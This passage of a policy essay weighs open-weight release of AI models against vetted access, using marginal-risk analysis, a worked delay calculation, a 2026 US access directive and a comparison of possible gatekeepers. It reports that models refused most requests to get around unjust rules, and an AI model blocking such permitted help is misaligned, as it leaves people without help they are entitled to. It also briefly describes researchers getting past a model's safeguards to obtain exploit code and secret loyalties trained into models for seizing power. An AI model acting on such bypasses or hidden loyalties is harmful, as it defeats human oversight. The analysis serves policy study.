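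Howard was right that weights would be hard to contain. But he also argued that developing a model can't be harmful, since a model does nothing until someone uses it. The attack on Hugging Face is hard to reconcile with this, because OpenAI was only testing its models, and an unreleased one did most of the damage. Howard could reply that testing counts as use, but then laws about use would have to cover developers before they release anything. He also thought there was plenty of time, citing an estimate that transformative AI had a less than 1 per cent chance of arriving by 2043. That estimate may still prove correct, but models learned to write working exploits within about three years.

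Events have partly supported Seger and colleagues. Companies now offer the controlled access they recommended, and GLM-5.3 has the kind of ability they worried about. But no confirmed attack yet shows that its release did more harm than good.

Anthropic did not sign the July letter but replied to it three days later. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that the company had never advocated a ban on open-weight models. He also opposed banning American businesses from using Chinese ones, since attackers are unlikely to be legitimate businesses. He wanted every sufficiently capable model, open or closed, to undergo mandatory safety testing before release. Alexander found the statement ambiguous because it praised open models "that don't have dangerous capabilities" when the industry expected open models to have dangerous hacking skills within a year. If mandatory tests blocked every model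 with such skills, the policy would amount to a ban on the most capable open models.

### What does a release add?

Many dangerous things are already possible without the latest model. Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and colleagues, in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (2024), therefore propose judging a release by its *marginal risk*, the harm it adds beyond what people could already do with existing tools. The analysis has six steps:

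1. Identify the threat, including who would attack whom and how.
2. Estimate how much of this harm already happens, or could happen, without the open model.
3. Examine how well existing defences work against it.
4. Look for evidence that the open model makes the harm more likely or more severe.
5. Work out how easily people could defend themselves against the extra harm.
6. State the assumptions and what remains uncertain.

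Kapoor and colleagues reviewed earlier studies of misuse and found them too incomplete to establish the marginal risk of open models. For example, a study showing that a chatbot can explain how to make a poison is little evidence of added risk if a search engine would have found the same explanation.

A gang that wants to hold a hospital to ransom could use an openly released model that writes exploits for known flaws. Gangs already carry out such attacks with pirated testing tools, published exploits and older models. To find out what the release adds, researchers could compare how often similar attackers succeed with the new model and with the tools they already have. Anthropic's tests of GLM-5.3 partly substitute for that comparison. GLM-5.3 sometimes took full control of a target program, while two other leading open-weight models never did, which suggests a real increase in what attackers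 can do. Mythos Preview could do the same, but that matters less because gangs can't normally use it. Hospitals can defend themselves with backups and patches. Patches would remove much of the added danger, but many hospitals are slow to install them. The main uncertainty is whether gangs are limited by a lack of exploits or by other things, such as the time it takes to move through a network and negotiate a ransom.

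In the biological example, a novice who wants to make a known virus can already find much of the work explained in papers and laboratory manuals, but still needs practical skill and may have to get an order past a DNA company's screening. In a 2024 study by the research organisation RAND, teams planned a biological attack with either the internet alone or the internet and an AI model, and the plans made with AI were not significantly better. In 2025 Anthropic ran a similar trial with Claude Opus 4, and people who had the model scored about 2.5 times as high as those who had only the internet. The trials were small and differed in other ways, but it would be unwise to rely on the earlier one. Both measured written plans, so they don't show whether anyone could have made the virus. The extra danger would be hard to defend against, because new vaccines and better ventilation take years.

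OpenAI directly compared the deliberately harmful copy of its own open-weight model with existing open models. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Eric Wallace and colleagues, 2025) reports that the copy was at most slightly better at biology. This result helped OpenAI decide to publish the original model.

The weakness of this reasoning is that the baseline rises with each release. Suppose each new open model makes an attacker 10 per cent more likely to succeed than the last one did. Every developer can truthfully say its release adds little, but after ten releases the attacker is 2.6 times as likely to succeed as before the first. A developer deciding about one model should compare it with what is available now, but a government deciding whether to allow open releases in general should compare the likely results of each policy over several years.

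### When publication helps defenders

Marginal risk can also be negative, if a release helps defenders more than attackers. The *offence–defence balance* describes which side a capability helps more when both have it. *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* (2020), by Toby Shevlane and Allan Dafoe, examines this balance for published research.

Publication is more likely to help defenders if they lack the knowledge and attackers already have it or would soon get it anyway. Defenders must also be able to understand and apply it. It helps if publication prompts more people to look for a solution, but an effective solution must exist and reach the people at risk cheaply and quickly.

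Software flaws often meet these conditions. A criminal may have found a flaw before the software's maker did, the maker knows how to repair it, and an automatic update can reach millions of computers. Shevlane and Dafoe warned AI researchers not to assume the same of their field. For example, if a model makes convincing fake videos, a software update can't make people better at recognising them by eye. The 2011 bird flu papers are a mixed case. Few attackers could have used them, and health officials could watch for the mutations, but a vaccine would still have taken months.

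The July letter argues that defenders need models as capable as the attackers' and that open models provide them. Amodei thinks broad access is at least as likely to favour attackers as defenders. He fears that a capable model could help someone quickly turn widely available materials into a pandemic virus, while a defence would take years. He has the stronger case on biology, because vaccination fails the last of Shevlane and Dafoe's conditions. Someone has to manufacture the doses and give them to people one at a time.

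The evidence on hacking is less clear. ITPro's *OpenAI says its new cyber-focused AI model found thousands of Linux kernel vulnerabilities* cites Google figures showing that the number of flaws disclosed each month more than doubled between the start of 2026 and October. The number that attackers exploited rose similarly, so defenders are finding many more flaws but not outpacing attackers. In November Linus Torvalds, who created the Linux kernel (the core of the operating system), wrote that fixes for it were arriving faster than new reports, adding that this "sounds lovely if true".

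Restricted models can also protect people who have no access to them. In November OpenAI announced GPT-6 Cyber, available at first only to some of its most closely vetted customers. Help Net Security's *OpenAI’s GPT-6 Cyber found 81 Firefox flaws earlier AI testing missed* (2026) reports that OpenAI used it to find 81 serious flaws in the Firefox browser and to write exploits for 948 flaws in the Linux kernel. Mozilla, which makes Firefox, has released fixes for many of the browser flaws, and Firefox users benefit from them without needing access to the model. But OpenAI chose which software to examine, and The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI opens GPT-6 Cyber to Daybreak Red customers* (2026) cites a TechCrunch report that the search for Linux flaws cost $1.2 million. Less popular programs may not get a similar search unless someone else pays for it.

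### Release now or wait?

A simple calculation can show when it is worth delaying a release. All the numbers here are invented, and they count the gains and losses to everyone. Suppose a developer believes that publishing a model's weights has a probability of 0.8 of doing good worth 10, and a probability of 0.2 of doing harm worth −30. The expected value of publishing now is

0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × (−30) = 2.

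This is better than never publishing, which is worth 0. But suppose the developer can spend a few months testing the model, at a cost of 1.5, and the tests reveal for certain whether publishing would do good or harm. The developer then publishes only in the good case, so waiting is worth

0.8 × 10 − 1.5 = 6.5.

A rival may publish an equally dangerous model in the meantime. If this happens with probability *q*, the harm occurs anyway in that share of the bad cases, so the value of waiting falls by 0.2 × 30 × *q* = 6*q*, to 6.5 − 6*q*.

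| Chance that a rival publishes (*q*) | Value of waiting | Value of publishing now |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6.5 | 2 |
| 0.25 | 5 | 2 |
| 0.5 | 3.5 | 2 |
| 0.75 | 2 | 2 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 2 |

Waiting is better as long as *q*, the chance that at least one rival publishes, is below 75 per cent. That chance rises with the number of rivals. If five rivals each have a 25 per cent chance of publishing and decide independently, *q* is 76 per cent, so publishing now is slightly better.

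If every developer reasons this way, they may all publish untested models, although everyone would be better off if they all waited. Amodei's mandatory testing would address this by lowering *q*, but only if it covered the rivals most likely to publish. He acknowledges that effective testing would need China's participation.

The result also depends on how good the tests are. If they detect only half of the harmful models, waiting is better only while *q* is below 0.5. Waiting loses less of the model's benefit if vetted users can use it during the tests. If that reduced the loss from 1.5 to 0.5, waiting would be better until *q* reached about 0.92, assuming perfect tests. This is a good argument for tiered access even when a developer intends to publish eventually.

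Increasing the possible loss changes the answer most. If the bad outcome were worth −3,000, as it might be for a model that could help start a pandemic, a one-in-2,000 chance of preventing it would justify losing 1.5 to a delay. Nobody knows the real probabilities well enough to calculate a precise answer, so the calculation is more useful for finding out whether two people disagree about the danger, the tests or the rivals.

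### The burden on honest users

Restriction harms some people who want nothing dangerous. *Blind Refusal* (Pattison, Manuali and Lazar, 2026) studied requests for help getting around rules that were unjust or absurd, came from an illegitimate authority, or had a justified exception. In one, a journalist faced censorship by an authoritarian government. The models refused 75.4 per cent of 14,650 such requests, often after recognising what was wrong with the rule. Another AI model wrote the requests and a third party's model judged the answers, so the rate may differ for real users. Vetting would not help many of these people. A journalist hiding from a government, for example, has good reason not to upload an identity document. An open-weight model on the journalist's own computer would leave no record with a provider, and someone could retrain it if it refused.

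Vetted users have complaints too. For the TechCrunch article *OpenAI released a new cybersecurity model. Is that enough?*, Tim Fernholz interviewed Max Justicz, who co-founded a robotics company and looks for software flaws as a hobby. Justicz had joined Daybreak Blue, the lower tier of OpenAI's programme for defenders. GPT-5.6 Sol took two hours to find him a flaw that could have let hackers take over servers running Ubuntu, a widely used version of Linux. He reported it and the maintainers fixed it. But he thought OpenAI had since "nerfed" Daybreak Blue, making it worse at finding flaws. Security professionals also told TechCrunch that restrictions hampered their work while criminals could use open-weight models with the safeguards removed.

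Justicz's experience supports both sides. He was an amateur with vetted access, and he protected a large number of servers, which is what the programme is for. But he got that access by uploading a photo of his driving licence, and an attacker with a clean record could do the same. If OpenAI did weaken the tier, it may have been trying to reduce this risk, but the change would also have made it harder for people like Justicz to find more flaws. He spent about $5,000 finding several exploits, a cost that would deter many volunteers even if the model never refused.

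OpenAI told TechCrunch that it wanted to expand Daybreak dramatically to include organisations of every size, independent researchers and open-source maintainers. It has also announced a $1 billion initiative to support defenders of critical infrastructure such as power grids and water systems. It plans to offer GPT-6 Cyber to everyone in the higher tier, Daybreak Red, but none of these measures directly addresses the complaint about Daybreak Blue.

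The company also upset members of the lower tier with a new rule about their data. According to Infobae's *OpenAI entrenará sus IA con chats de expertos en ciberseguridad* (2026), OpenAI emailed them in October to say that from 29 November it would train its models on Daybreak Blue sessions in personal accounts, even if the user had opted out. Until then, members had to turn on a security setting that kept their data out of training. Business accounts were exempt. OpenAI said the change would help it strengthen safeguards against misuse.

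A session may contain a client's private code or an unfixed flaw. A model trained on the flaw might later reveal it to someone else. OpenAI had not explained whether it would filter out such material or whether its staff would read it. In the same email, OpenAI announced that from 20 November individuals could no longer use Daybreak Blue through their own software without the usual refusals. They could continue in Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, or move to a business account, which suits a company better than a hobbyist.

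After members protested, OpenAI sent a second email promising a way to opt out, the technology site The Decoder reported. According to The Vanguard USA, CyberScoop reported on 5 November that OpenAI had told customers they could keep opting out of having their Daybreak use train its models. If OpenAI does this, members will be able to keep their use out of training, but individuals will still lose direct access through their own software.

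## Who decides who is trusted?

Whoever runs a trusted-user programme also holds power that could be abused. In Plato's *Republic*, Glaucon tells of a shepherd who finds a ring that makes him invisible, seduces the queen, kills the king and takes the throne. Glaucon claims that even a just man would behave no better with such a ring. The Roman poet Juvenal asked who would guard the guards, although he meant guards hired to keep a wife faithful. The question became practical for AI in June 2026, when the US government began to influence who could use the most capable models.

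### Nineteen days in June

President Trump's executive order of 2 June, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, invites developers to ask whether a model they are building is a "covered frontier model". The director of the National Security Agency decides this with the help of a classified test of hacking ability. A developer can then let the government examine the model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other "trusted partners", and work with officials to choose those partners. Participation is voluntary, and the order does not authorise any compulsory licence.

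On 9 June, Anthropic released two versions of one model. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was for the public, while Mythos 5 had fewer and was for members of Project Glasswing. Three days later, the Commerce Department ordered the company to stop every foreign national from using either model, inside or outside the United States. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says the order covered the company's own foreign employees and gave no details of the security concern. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality as they logged in, so it switched off both models for everyone.

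The order followed a report by Amazon researchers, who had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the researchers got the model to identify several software flaws and to write code showing how to exploit one of them. The Commerce Department also cited the danger that foreign military intelligence services would use the models. Anthropic had itself warned in April that Mythos was too good at hacking to release widely, so the government had some reason to take a possible gap in the safeguards seriously.

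Anthropic tested the technique and found that several weaker models could identify the same flaws, and that every model it tried could write the same exploit. If so, the marginal risk was close to zero. Anthropic stood to benefit from that result, but Alex Stamos, a former security chief at Facebook, reached a similar conclusion after reading an analysis of Amazon's research. He said that "pretty much nobody in the cybersecurity industry" saw a factual basis for the order. The Winnipeg Free Press' *OpenAI limits its latest ChatGPT product to Trump-approved customers during cybersecurity review* adds that he found no risks beyond those that other public models, including Chinese ones, already posed.

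On 26 June, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote to Anthropic that it could give Mythos 5 to "certain trusted partners" (Wingrove and Metz, 2026, *Anthropic's Mythos 5 AI model cleared by U.S. for wider use*). For a few days, approved organisations could use this version, which had fewer safeguards, while the safer version, Fable 5, stayed unavailable to everyone.

OpenAI announced its own restriction the same day. At the government's request, it first released GPT-5.6 Sol to a small group of partners. AsiaOne's *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers* (2026) puts their number at about 20 and says the administration had approved them. OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) says only that the company had told the government who the partners were, which would be a much weaker form of control. OpenAI said this kind of process should not become the "long-term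 default" because it kept the best tools from people who needed them, including defenders and partners abroad. It accepted the limit as the quickest route to a wider release and has since released the model to the public.

The government lifted its controls on Anthropic's models on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day, 19 days after the order. Anthropic had trained a new filter that it says blocks the reported technique more than 99 per cent of the time, though it also blocks harmless programming requests more often. The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return* links the decision to Anthropic's security commitments, which were to give officials earlier access to its most capable models, warn them promptly about ways around its safeguards, and provide computing power for government research.

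A short pause to investigate a possible failure can be reasonable even if the failure turns out to be minor. But without published reasons, outsiders could not tell whether this was such a case or other motives had played a part. The administration had been feuding with Anthropic for months over limits the company wanted on military use of its models. The request to OpenAI suggests that officials' concerns went beyond Anthropic, but it doesn't show that they treated the two companies alike. Lori Trahan, a Democratic member of Congress, complained that the administration was deciding company by company who got access, without any law, process or oversight.

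### What a passport can show

Nationality is somewhat useful to a gatekeeper because an official can check it, and a government can prosecute someone within its borders more easily than someone in a hostile country. Foreign intelligence services may also be able to pressure their own countries' citizens. But Bruce Ivins and the NSA contractor Harold Martin were both American. The June directive barred foreign researchers whom Anthropic had worked with for years, but did not bar Americans nobody had vetted.

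Suppose, using invented figures, that a model has 80 million foreign users and 20 million American ones, and that two in a million of the foreigners are dangerous, compared with one in a million of the Americans. The model then has 160 dangerous foreign users and 20 dangerous American ones. Barring all foreigners would exclude the 160 and leave the 20 with access. Barring 80 million users at random would exclude about 144 dangerous people. Most of the benefit therefore comes from having fewer users, and selecting them by nationality excludes only about 16 more dangerous people.

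A rule aimed at particular countries would be easier to defend. In Mondaq's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls To Advanced AI Models*, lawyers at Mayer Brown accept that there was evidence of a risk from foreign military intelligence, but say it was unprecedented to require a licence for every foreign person, whatever their country or purpose. They also question whether the department had the authority to treat remote use of a hosted model as an export. It had told companies for years that using software over the internet was not an export, and a bill in Congress would give it new power over remote access.

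Lutnick's second letter relied less on nationality. It exempted foreign employees of Anthropic and approved partners from the licence requirement for Mythos 5, in effect treating a worker's employer as more important than their nationality.

In November the Commerce Department chose a narrower test for remote access to AI chips. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* explains that exporters need a licence to supply a data centre anywhere in the world if it will offer a covered customer more computing power than about 750 of Nvidia's H100 chips. The rule covers companies that have their headquarters, or whose ultimate parent has its headquarters, in Macau or one of 22 other countries, including China and Russia. It therefore doesn't cover a Chinese engineer at a French company. A Chinese company might try to evade the rule by using a foreign front company,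 as A. Q. Khan's buyers did, so suppliers must also investigate who owns their customers.

### Companies as kingmakers

AI companies were choosing among their customers well before the government intervened. Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* describes organisations lobbying Anthropic for two months to get Mythos Preview. Security firms used to compete mainly on staff, data and equipment, and now also compete on which models they can use.

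Suppose two small firms bid to test a bank's systems, and only one has access to the best hacking model. That firm may be able to find more flaws for less money and so win the contract. If it keeps winning, it will have more clients and better references when it next applies for access. The excluded firm may have been just as honest and competent, but its record will look worse each year.

The provider also has commercial interests. It earns money from the customers it approves, so it may prefer a large customer to an equally trustworthy small one. If it sells security products, some applicants will be its competitors. Starting with large companies can be justified on security grounds, since a repair by Apple or Microsoft protects a great many people. Favouritism and good security policy could therefore produce almost the same list of approved customers.

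Government review could restrain a biased company. The US officials who help Anthropic vet applicants for its highest tier may also know about a foreign intelligence connection that the company would miss. But their role gives them influence over which private firms get ahead, and a firm that has criticised the administration may wonder whether its criticism will count against it. No evidence has emerged that this has happened, but applicants have no independent way to check.

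### A rulebook few people can read

The order of 2 June gave officials 60 days to design the voluntary framework. They finished on time, but the White House decided not to publish the framework. Forlini (2026) reports that only a select group of companies would know the details. The order had classified the hacking test, but Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026) reports that the order had not classified the framework and that people in the field had expected to see it.

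Keeping the test secret makes sense, because a developer that knew the questions could train a model to hide its ability. It is harder to see why applicants should not know who qualifies as a trusted partner or how to become one. Fortune (2026) reports that the public and much of the industry could not find out which models the framework covered or who the partners were. Smaller developers were unhappy about this. In mid-October, Conner was still asking in *The Many Open Questions* (2026) which models were covered and who had access to the framework.

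People also dispute whether the framework is really voluntary. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* calls it voluntary "in name only". In Mondaq's *New Executive Order Sets Voluntary Framework For AI Oversight And Cybersecurity*, the law firm Lewis Brisbois says more cautiously that companies may feel obliged to take part because refusing could damage their reputation or bring national security scrutiny. Anthropic's 19 days without Fable 5 would make that fear reasonable, even though the directive rested on different legal powers.

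The informal approach also limits what the government can do. A source quoted in Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026) said that the framework relied on companies wanting to be in the government's "good graces", and that China did not care about being in them. The framework does not restrict open models after release. The developers most willing to cooperate may therefore face the most delay, while GLM-5.3 remains available to anyone who can run it.

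### People outside the circle

At a G7 lunch in June, President Macron warned that American AI companies would suffer if Washington could "turn off the switch" from one day to the next. The National Law Review's *Choosing Between U.S. and Chinese AI Models* notes that Washington had just done this to most of the world, through an unpublished letter. After Fable 5 returned in July, Mythos 5 was still available only to approved American institutions. Attackers could use an open-weight model against a European power company that had no access to the best model for finding its own weaknesses.

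The status of foreign governments is also uncertain. In August, Axios could not establish whether any could become trusted partners (*White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps*, 2026). Some have access in practice. Britain's AI Security Institute, for example, helped test Fable 5's safeguards before its release, but that access depended on Anthropic's cooperation and did not give British hospitals a right to use the model.

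Countries that cannot rely on American models have a reason to adopt Chinese ones they can download. In mid-2026, Chinese models processed about 61 per cent of the text sent through OpenRouter, a service that passes users' requests to many models, according to the National Law Review. They were already popular because they are cheap, so the share does not measure the effect of the June directive. But restricting access to protect American security could push foreign customers towards models that no American provider can monitor.

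Small American organisations are better placed in principle. Trump's order directs officials to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get cybersecurity tools, including covered frontier models "where appropriate". But a rural hospital may have no security specialist to operate such a model, and would probably gain more from an outside firm that could scan its systems and install fixes.

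### Power for whoever holds the strongest models

More than unfair competition, critics of restriction fear that a government or company that reserves powerful AI for itself might use it to take control of a country. Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar (2025) examine this danger in *AI-Enabled Coups*. Anyone trying to seize power has so far needed many other people, such as soldiers, police and officials, and has failed when enough of them refused. If AI systems could do their work, a leader would need far fewer people to cooperate.

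Davidson and colleagues describe three ways someone could use AI to seize power. A head of state could replace soldiers and officials with AI systems that are openly loyal to him. Someone at a developer could train a secret loyalty into a model, which an army or ministry then adopts without knowing about the loyalty. Or a small group could keep for itself AI that is far better at strategy, hacking or weapons design than anything its opponents have. They recommend clear rules against using AI to seize power, audits that look for secret loyalties, and giving several institutions access to the strongest systems so that they can check one another.

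Vetted access makes the third danger worse if very few people have access, and the developer's own staff always have it. The unreleased model responsible for most of the attack on Hugging Face was available to people at OpenAI but not to any customers. Vetting only outsiders does nothing to stop a chief executive or a few engineers who want to use such a model for themselves.

How worrying this is depends on whether AI will become reliable enough to replace an army or a civil service, which today's models can't do, and on how far ahead of its rivals the group is. Nobody can yet measure either. If rivals can match a capability within four to seven months, as recent estimates for hacking suggest, the group has little time to exploit it, though a few months might be enough if AI begins to improve itself quickly.

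The people who reach high office may also be worse than average. In *Reducing Long-Term Risks from Malevolent Actors* (2020), David Althaus and Tobias Baumann argue that people with strong psychopathic, narcissistic, manipulative or sadistic traits are a serious danger in power and may be more likely to seek it. Their examples include Hitler, Stalin and Mao. Suppose that 1 per cent of people have these traits and are five times as likely as others to seek a powerful position. They would then make up about 5 per cent of the candidates, and a larger share of the winners if charm and ruthlessness also help them win.

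Althaus and Baumann want researchers to develop tests of malevolence that candidates can't fake. Such a test would raise false alarms, as the polygraph does, but it might be more practical for leaders than for AI users, because a country could investigate a few hundred candidates closely. Whoever ran the test could end a political career. Divided power and fixed terms are less precise, but they also limit the harm from leaders who pass the test.

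In *Reasoning through arguments against taking AI safety seriously*, Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist who has long warned about AI, says he wants institutions that prevent any one person, company or government from abusing the power of advanced AI. He thinks these institutions would still be missing even if researchers learned how to control the technology.

### Would open release spread power?

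Some people conclude that everyone should have the weights. Citizens could then use the same AI as their rulers to expose abuses and defend themselves against hacking, and no company or president could switch it off.

But if a model's weights are public, a would-be dictator can download them too, and no provider could then cut him off. Public weights also don't make people equally powerful. A government with large data centres could run a million copies of a model to read citizens' messages, while an opposition group might be able to afford ten. The government would also have police to act on what it found. For surveillance and propaganda, which benefit from many copies, who has the computing power may matter more than who has the weights.

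The opposite problem arises with biological weapons, where one capable person with one copy might be enough.

Having several gatekeepers would avoid some of the dangers of both policies. If courts, legislatures, universities, journalists and rival companies had access to a hosted model, no single official could keep it for allies, and a terrorist still could not download it. This would not work if one government could order every provider to cut them off at once. They would therefore need legal protection, and some would need access through another country.

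### Comparing the gatekeepers

A company, a national government, an international body and an independent licensing board would each have different weaknesses. No international body or independent licensing board yet decides who can access AI models, so the table describes how these two would probably work.

| Gatekeeper | Accountable to | Speed | Expertise | Appeal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Company | Owners, customers and the law | Days or weeks | Knows the model; knows less about spies | Usually to the same company |
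| National government | Voters, legislature and courts | Hours in an emergency | Has secret intelligence; may lack AI specialists | Courts, often slowly |
| International body | Member states | Months or years to agree rules | Can recruit from many countries | Depends on the treaty |
| Licensing board | The law that created it | Weeks or months | Can appoint specialists | A hearing, then the courts |

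The company that sells the model is best placed to make routine decisions, because it can see how a customer uses the model and withdraw access the same day. Its main weakness is that it judges the people who pay it. NSO Group had the same conflict of interest. It said it vetted its customers, but it sold spyware to governments that used it against journalists and activists.

A government can override a careless or greedy company, and voters can eventually remove that government. But a government also has soldiers, police and political enemies, so its misuse of AI could be the hardest to stop. It may also lack the staff to decide who can be trusted. Saif Khan, a technology adviser in the Biden administration, complained in an interview quoted by PYMNTS that the government had hired no experts for this work and was running an "opaque, almost vibes-based system".

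An international body would be the fairest option for countries that have no leading AI company. But great powers would have to give it authority over their own developers, and they refused something similar when the Baruch Plan failed. Its members would also include governments that abuse their citizens, so it would need strong rules about which members could receive a model.

An independent board could set the standards and hear appeals, much as medical boards license and discipline doctors. Established companies might dominate it because they employ most of the experts, and could then set requirements that new competitors can't afford to meet. Just Security argues that the US president could not have created a compulsory system by order without an existing statute or a new act of Congress. *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight*, from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights,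 points out that the government's hacking test provides a way to measure when a model has become dangerous, which a licensing system would need.

If a board, companies and the government shared the work of deciding who is trusted, each could do less damage. The board could publish the criteria, companies could apply them, and the government could object on the basis of secret intelligence, which a judge could examine in private. This would be slower than a company deciding alone, so emergencies would need a separate procedure. For example, an official might be able to suspend access for ten days, after which it would return unless a judge extended the suspension.

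### What a rejected applicant can do now

Published criteria, such as those for Anthropic's tiers, are the most common protection so far. The Commerce Department announced its November chip rule publicly and invited comments (Bureau of Industry and Security, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology*, 2026). Comments are due 60 days after the rule takes effect, so companies must obey it before officials have considered their objections. The June directive and the August framework offered the public even less.

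Applicants have weaker rights to an explanation. In June the government did not tell even Anthropic exactly what it was worried about. Giving reasons can help an attacker, since a criminal who learns that a fake company was rejected for being too new can buy an older one. A gatekeeper could still tell applicants which requirement they failed without describing how it found out.

A firm that Anthropic rejects can reapply, but Anthropic makes the decision again. Scientists denied access to dangerous germs, by contrast, can appeal. Trump's order creates no rights that anyone can enforce in court against the government. Still, one Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued over the June directive, arguing that it exceeded the Commerce Department's authority. Such a case can set limits for the future, but courts seldom move fast enough to help a business that loses a tool for 19 days.

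Outside experts already test the models and their safeguards. According to Anthropic, government researchers examined Fable 5's protections before and after the June repairs and found both versions extremely strong. But no AI company appears to have published an independent audit of which applicants it accepts and refuses. An auditor could read a random sample of decisions to check whether similar firms got the same answer, or submit test applications that differed only in the applicant's country or size. The auditor would need access to confidential files, but could publish the approval rates and the number of unexplained differences without naming any applicant.
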